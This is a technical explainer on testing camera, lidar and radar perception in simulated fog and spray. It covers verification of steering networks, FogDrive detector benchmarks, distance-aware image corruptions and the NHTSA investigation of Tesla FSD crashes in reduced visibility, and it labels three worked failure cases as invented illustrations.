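Separate distance errors for each pixel are harder to verify. If the distance to a car 50 m away may be wrong by up to 10% either way, the transmission at a visibility of 100 m lies between 0.19 and 0.26. If every pixel can take any value in that range, the verifier must also cover a speckled car, as if parts of it were in thicker fog than others. Giving each object a single shared error avoids this, but a scene with ten objects then has 11 unknowns instead of one. Splitting the range of each unknown into ten would create 100 billion combinations. Verifiers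 split ranges only where necessary, but the amount of computation can still grow quickly.

Real distance errors aren't always uniform across an object either. An estimate may be wrong for a car's windows and right for its doors, and a proof that assumes one error per car would not cover that image.

### Steering networks in simulated fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to use a physics-based fog model in a proof but gave it up. They were verifying small networks that steer a car in CARLA from camera images. Fog computed with the image equation matched CARLA's own fog fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road, but the networks reacted far more strongly to the computed fog. Two fogs with similar pixels can therefore affect steering very differently, and a proof for one may not hold for the other. The comparison doesn't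 show which is closer to real fog, because CARLA's fog is also simulated.

The researchers instead captured clear and foggy images from the same positions and blended them with a strength s from 0 to 1. They did the same for night and low sun. At each position, they split the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN builds on, to calculate bounds on how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. The finer split mattered in practice, because with only four pieces one of the bounds was 7% above the permitted limit.

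They derived that limit from the width of the lane. The car had 67 cm of room on each side and drove at 20 mph. A steering error of 0.84° would use up that room in 1.85 s, so the average error along the route had to stay below 0.84°. There were 12 combinations of network, road and altered condition:

| | Car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the verifier | 5 | 0 |
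| Not certified | 2 | 5 |

No certified network left its lane. The researchers chose the figure of 1.85 s to fit the results on one highway, which accounts for six of the 12 cases, so only the six cases on the other road are an independent check. Four of those six agree, including one certified case.

Ghalan and colleagues also report failures between the conditions they tested. One network, trained only in clear weather, had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. In simulation, it left its lane on every foggy lap. The researchers attribute this to the failure at 0.41, but those laps took place in full fog, where the average error was within the limit. A more likely explanation is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A car that steers too far left in one bend and too far right in another can have a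 small average error and still leave its lane in both. The car may also have drifted to positions that the captured images didn't cover.

The intermediate pictures are not physical fogs either. Halfway between clear air and a computed fog of 100 m visibility, the transmission is 0.87 at 10 m and 0.52 at 100 m. These values correspond to visibilities of about 220 m and 470 m, so the picture applies much denser fog to a pixel at 10 m than to one at 100 m. A failure at a strength of 0.41 therefore needs a second test with fog computed at a single intermediate density.

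Two cases that the verifier did not certify, fog and night for a network trained in all conditions, depend on another unrealistic assumption, that the strength can change completely between neighbouring positions only about 14 m apart. At any single strength, the network's average error stayed within the limit. In fog, this resembles the problem with independent pixels, since it allows full fog to appear and disappear every 14 m along the road. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would exclude such roads but still allow patchy fog.

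### Learned weather in a proof

Some effects, such as snow on a road sign, are hard to write as an equation. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) instead use a generator, a network that has learned a weather effect from pairs of images. The generator takes a clear image and a short list of numbers, z, and produces an altered image. The researchers connect the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network, for every z up to a chosen size. They applied the method to small images, including CIFAR-10 pictures with fog.

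Image generators often end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many verifiers can't bound tightly. Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a failure that exists only because the lines are too loose, they tighten the lines around that failure and run the verifier again. This gave significantly more precise results than earlier methods.

The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it can't produce dense fog, a successful proof doesn't apply to dense fog, and z doesn't reveal the gap because it isn't expressed as visibility in metres. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but point out that a failed proof is still useful because it supplies a picture that people can inspect. If the picture looks like plausible weather, the classifier is at fault. If not, the generator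 needs more training. A successful proof supplies no such picture, so the tester has to check separately that the generator can reproduce real images, preferably ones with measured visibility.

### Networks too large to verify

These proofs take more computation for larger networks. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has about 100,000 ReLUs, and they had to train it specially because their original steering network required too much computation to verify. Many detectors for full-size camera images are far larger.

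For such a detector, a tester can increase the fog in small steps instead of using a binary search. By the image equation, about 265 well-spaced values of α are enough to go from clear air to a visibility of 100 m without changing any pixel within 100 m by more than one grey level per step. The steps should be smallest in thin fog, where distant pixels change fastest. This method would catch a failure as wide as the one the binary search missed in the truck image, but it is not a proof, because the detector could still fail between two steps.

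## Which failures remain when the physics is right

A weather test usually produces a list of objects that the system missed or falsely detected. Some of these errors come from a weakness in the detector and others from a fault in the simulated weather, and the altered images rarely make clear which. A tester can tell them apart by rebuilding the weather in stages and noting when each error disappears.

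### Checking one reported failure

Before starting, the tester should confirm that the system handles the clear recording correctly. If it misses the object there too, the weather isn't the cause. The check then has five steps:

1. Restate the severity as a visibility, V = 3d/−ln(t), where d is the object's distance and t is the transmission measured from its contrast in linear light.
2. Render the weather again using scene distance. Do this once at the visibility the tester meant to simulate and once at the visibility from step 1.
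3. Add the sensor model, such as noise and exposure for a camera, or the detection threshold and the water film for a lidar.
4. Change one component at a time, and repeat each version with different random noise or drops.
5. Look for a real recording of the same kind of object at a similar distance and visibility.

In step 4, the tester should both remove components from the full simulation and add them one at a time to the clear recording. If fog and noise can each cause a miss alone, the miss remains when either one is removed, so both look harmless. Adding each one separately shows that both matter. Removal is still needed because some misses can occur only when the two are combined.

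Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't eliminate it. If a detector finds the object in all 20 repeats, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

A missed object counts as a failure only if it is within d_max, the distance at which its contrast with the fog falls to the lowest level the detector should handle. The examples below again set this minimum contrast to 0.05.

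### Three invented cases

The next three cases, including all their detector results, are invented. In the two camera cases, the fog has a pixel value of 200, the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the program blends the fog in linear light.

In the first case, a tester wants fog with 100 m visibility but uses a uniform blend that lets 22% of the light through at every distance. The detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes 12 m ahead. At 12 m, 22% transmission corresponds to a visibility of only 24 m.

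Real fog with 100 m visibility would let 70% of the light through. The pedestrian and the road have pixel values of 60 and 110 in the clear image. In the correct fog they are 20 levels apart, compared with 4 in the blend. The detector now finds the pedestrian, and still does when the tester adds noise, because the difference in light between pedestrian and road is about 15 times the noise of a single pixel that holds 10,000 electrons at full brightness.

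The failure at 100 m has therefore disappeared, but the detector may still miss the pedestrian in the second rendering, at 24 m. It should succeed there, because the pedestrian's contrast with the fog behind is still about 0.2, four times the threshold. If it doesn't, this is a different failure, which matters only for a vehicle that may drive in such dense fog.

In the second case, the same blend makes the detector miss a car 90 m ahead that is half as bright as the fog. This time the blend is too thin, because a transmission of 22% at 90 m corresponds to a visibility of about 180 m. In the 100 m fog the tester wanted, only 7% of the light would get through and the car's contrast would be 0.03, so a miss would not count as a failure.

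In fog with 180 m visibility, the car's contrast is 0.11, and the detector should find such a car out to nearly 140 m. When the tester renders that fog with the correct distances, the detector still misses the car. It also misses the car in fog without noise but finds it in a clear image with noise, so the fog causes the miss.

The car is 20 pixels wide, so its small size may contribute to the miss. A simulator can separate size from contrast by placing the same car at 45 m in fog with 90 m visibility. The transmission stays the same, but the car looks twice as wide. If the detector finds the car at 45 m, the original miss required both low contrast and small size.

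Fog chambers are too short to provide a real image for comparison at 90 m, so the image would have to come from a fixed camera beside a foggy road.

In the third case, a tester scatters random points behind a lorry in a lidar recording to imitate spray, and the detector reports a car there. Instead of a visibility, the tester records the lorry's speed, the water depth and the number of false points. The tester then replaces the random points with simulated spray clusters and runs 50 scans of each version:

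| Version (invented results) | Scans with a false car |
|---|---|
| Random points | 41 |
| Spray clusters | 18 |
| Spray clusters and missing road points | 20 |
| Spray clusters, missing road points and a wet sensor cover | 1 |

The false car appears less often with realistic clusters but doesn't go away. The missing road points make little difference. The last row doesn't show an improvement in safety, because the wet cover also removes most of the points on the lorry itself.

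Object tracking may discard the false car if the 18 scans are scattered. But ten consecutive scans from a lidar that scans ten times per second would show the car for a full second, which could make the vehicle brake.

Because the cluster model was fitted to a small car and a van, only a recording made behind a lorry can settle this case.

### Lost information or unfamiliar fog

In the second case, it is unclear why the detector missed a car that was still visible. The fog may have removed too much information for any detector to succeed, or this detector may never have learned what cars look like in fog. To tell which, a tester can train a copy of the detector on the same fog. If the copy finds a car that the original missed, the image still contained enough information to detect it.

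Panwar and colleagues made this comparison with the 666 simulated scenes of FogDrive. Besides the clear-trained camera detector, a YOLOv8-m, they trained a separate copy on each fog density. They also tried programs that remove fog from an image before the clear-trained detector sees it. The mAP scores were:

| Method | Clear | Light fog (about 165 m) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
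| Trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Clear-trained, after the best fog removal | – | 0.627 | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Trained on the same fog | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |
| Share of the loss that fog training recovered | – | 101% | 110% | 89% |

The last row divides the gain from fog training by what the clear-trained detector lost in fog. In dense fog, for example, training regained 0.375 of the 0.420 lost. Cars that left no trace in the image can't explain that 0.375, because neither detector could find them. Most of the loss in this simulated fog therefore came from the clear-trained detector's unfamiliarity with fog.

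The remaining 11% is only a rough measure of lost information. Better training might recover more of it, and clear-weather performance isn't an upper limit, since the detector trained on moderate fog exceeded it. Panwar and colleagues suggest that moderate fog makes the task easier by muting the background while leaving the labelled vehicles visible.

Missing labels may also contribute. Panwar and colleagues audited their labels and found that only about 72% of vehicles roughly 70 to 100 m away were labelled. A detector's score falls when it finds an unlabelled vehicle, and these vehicles are easier to find in clear weather than in fog.

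The type of vehicle made a large difference in dense fog:

| Vehicle | Clear-trained, clear images | Clear-trained, dense fog | Fog-trained, dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 0.839 | 0.440 | 0.867 |
| Van or large SUV | 0.740 | 0.284 | 0.674 |
| Truck or bus | 0.498 | 0.092 | 0.400 |

For passenger cars, fog training recovered the whole loss. The remaining shortfall in the overall score comes entirely from the larger vehicles.

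The full recovery for cars is surprising because the labels extend to 100 m while the visibility is 50 m. There may be few labelled cars at the far end, or the detector may have learned to use very faint traces. At 70 m, even a black car would differ from white fog by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. Noise in a real image would partly hide such a trace, but Panwar and colleagues describe no camera noise in their fog model, so the fog-trained detector could score lower on real camera images.

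The fog-trained detectors also had an unusual advantage, because each was tested at exactly the fog density it had trained on, while fog on the road varies. The recovered share should also fall as fog gets thicker. In Chaar and Weidl's simulated fog with 25 m visibility, the same calculation gives only 54%.

Removing the fog before detection recovered 40% to 50% of the loss. The program that restored the images most faithfully was no better for detection than a 2009 method that uses the dark channel. By SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, the older method's output was less like the clear image than the foggy input was, but it raised the contrast of vehicle outlines. A tester therefore can't judge from image similarity alone how much a weather effect will disturb a detector.

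### Lidar and radar in FogDrive

For lidar, training made much less difference. Panwar and colleagues trained TransFusion-L, a lidar detector, on different kinds of simulated fog and tested it on all three densities:

| Training fog | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Dense | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.764 |
| Mixture, about the same amount of data | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.783 |
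| Mixture, three times the data | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.758 |

Training on dense fog instead of light fog raised the score in dense fog by only 0.009. Every version scored 0.13 to 0.16 lower in dense fog than in light fog. This is consistent with a loss of information, because dense fog leaves almost no lidar returns beyond about 36 m, and training can't restore missing points. That distance depends on how reflective the simulation assumes objects are.

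The comparison with the camera is not exact. The lidar experiment has no detector trained on clear data, so it doesn't show how much such a detector would lose. It also covers only the area within 40 m of the car in each direction, which leaves out most of the region where the lidar is blind. Panwar and colleagues chose the best training checkpoint separately for each test set, which somewhat inflates the scores and makes the small differences between them unreliable.

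Adding radar to a detector that already used camera and lidar helped a little:

| Sensors | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.655 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.663 |

The gain is smallest in dense fog, so the radar doesn't seem to have replaced what the fog removed. The radar covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles in range and lacked radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly each object reflects. Some of the gain may also come from extra training rather than the radar. Panwar and colleagues describe training the camera and lidar version for 8 rounds, then the radar parts for 5 more and the whole model for another 8.

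FogDrive is itself a simulation, so it shows what happens when fog follows the equations, which may differ from what happens on a foggy road. In real fog, the detectors Mohamed and Huang trained on fog did no better than one trained on clear conditions. FogDrive also contains no pedestrians or cyclists, so its results don't cover cases such as the missed pedestrian above.

### Flat and distance-aware effects on the same models

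FogDrive has no overlays, so it can't show how much a test result changes when the simulated weather depends on distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) made that comparison for a wider range of image effects in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. They compared the 2D effects of ImageNet-C with 20 effects of their own, most of which use the shape of the scene. Their fog follows the image equation, and their motion blur is stronger for near objects than for distant ones.

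They applied 14 of the new effects at five strengths to 16,000 images of indoor scenes. Where an effect had a flat counterpart, as fog does, they adjusted its strength until both versions had the same average SSIM. The models had to estimate which way each surface in the image faces. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100, for five of the seven models:

| Model | Flat effects | Distance-aware set |
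|---|---|---|
| UNet | 8.15 | 7.08 |
| DPT, a newer design | 7.47 | 6.89 |
| DPT with more varied training data | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| The same, also trained on flat effects | 5.78 | 5.94 |
| The same, also trained on flat and 3D effects | 5.32 | 5.42 |

All seven models ranked in the same order on both sets, so a developer who only wanted to pick the best one could have used the flat effects.

The benefit of retraining was harder to judge because it depended on the test set. Training on flat effects reduced error by 10% on flat effects but by only 3% on the distance-aware set. A developer who both retrained and tested a model with overlays would have measured about three times the gain found on the distance-aware set. Kar and colleagues found a similar gap with image classifiers, where adding one training method, DeepAugment, to another, AugMix, helped much more on flat effects than on distance-aware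 ones.

They also measured whether the UNet model made large errors on the same images under different effects. The average correlation was 0.32 between two flat effects, 0.28 between two distance-aware effects and 0.30 between a flat effect and a distance-aware one, so a large error under one effect only weakly predicted a large error under another. These averages include unrelated pairs such as blur and fog, so they don't show how closely errors under flat fog match those under distance-aware fog.

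The scores average over all the effects in each set, so none of the figures isolates fog. Matching by SSIM also only roughly equalizes the strength of two effects, as the fog-removal results in FogDrive suggest. Two fogs with equal SSIM may leave a distant car with very different contrast, and the matched strengths don't correspond to any stated visibility.

Kar and colleagues also created three of their effects twice, once with true distances and once with distances that a network had estimated from the image. The models' errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, which is encouraging for testers without measured distances. However, this again compares one simulation with another. No one has tested whether using distance would improve on the flat fog overlay's correlation of 0.349 with real fog.

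### Sorting the failures

The evidence supports the following placements, though many are only inferences. "Disappears" means that the failure should go away once the weather has the correct physics at the intended visibility:

| Failure | Placement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrian or car missed in uniform haze | Disappears | Inferred from the image equation |
| White lane markings lost when a brightness shift reaches 255 | Disappears in fog | Inferred from the pixel arithmetic |
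| Steering that reacts to a fog pattern flickering between frames | Disappears | Inferred |
| Vehicles missed in fog by a camera detector trained on clear images | Remains | Measured in simulated fog by Panwar and colleagues; inferred for real fog |
| False vehicles in spray | Remains | Measured in real spray behind a car and a van; inferred for lorries |
| Distant car missed in fog but found in a uniform blend | Only the physics reveals it | Inferred from the image equation |
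| Objects beyond a lidar's reach in dense fog | Only the physics reveals it | Measured with real lidars in a fog chamber |
| Small objects lost in camera noise | Only the physics reveals it | Inferred from photon statistics |
| Errors that persist after training on flat effects | Only the physics reveals it | Measured in simulation by Kar and colleagues |

None of these experiments tested one detector on the same scene with an overlay, a physics-based model and real weather, so even the measured rows involve some inference. For example, FogDrive shows that a clear-trained detector misses many vehicles in distance-based fog, but it does not show whether the detector would miss the same vehicles in an overlay.

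A placement also applies to a type of failure, not to every example of it. For instance, missing the car at 90 m counts as a failure when visibility is 180 m but not when it is 100 m, even though the detector and the car are the same.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

Crash investigations are another source of real counterparts. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road with cameras only. The driver must supervise it and be ready to take over.

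NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the count had risen to nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras' view had degraded or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

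Tesla has since updated the part of the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting over part of the period.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more recent incidents for review. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant. It is not a finding that the vehicles are defective. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as ongoing.

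The crashes show that perception systems also miss vehicles in poor visibility on real roads, but not whether a simulation would have predicted those failures. The agency's summaries give no visibility or detection distance for any crash, and some crashes involved glare or dust, which a fog model doesn't cover. Land Line found that nearly all 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so the file adds little. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance the cars drove in similar conditions.

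In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent in July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the missing figures, including the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where known. If the agency publishes these distances, a tester could compare them directly with d_max.

The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and why Tesla changed one such alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Detection scores such as mAP don't measure any of this, so a weather test of a driver-assistance system needs a separate requirement for the warning.

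The limit d_max can be used to set a visibility threshold for alerting the driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h. If the driver needs 2.5 s to take over and the car then brakes at 6 m/s², it travels about 115 m before it stops. For a car ahead that is half as bright as the fog, d_max falls to 115 m when the visibility is about 150 m. The system should therefore alert the driver before the visibility drops below 150 m, or slow down by itself.

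A tester can check this by thickening the simulated fog in small steps and noting the visibility at which the alert first appears. At 90 km/h, an alert that first appears when visibility is down to 100 m comes too late, even if the detector still finds every car it should.
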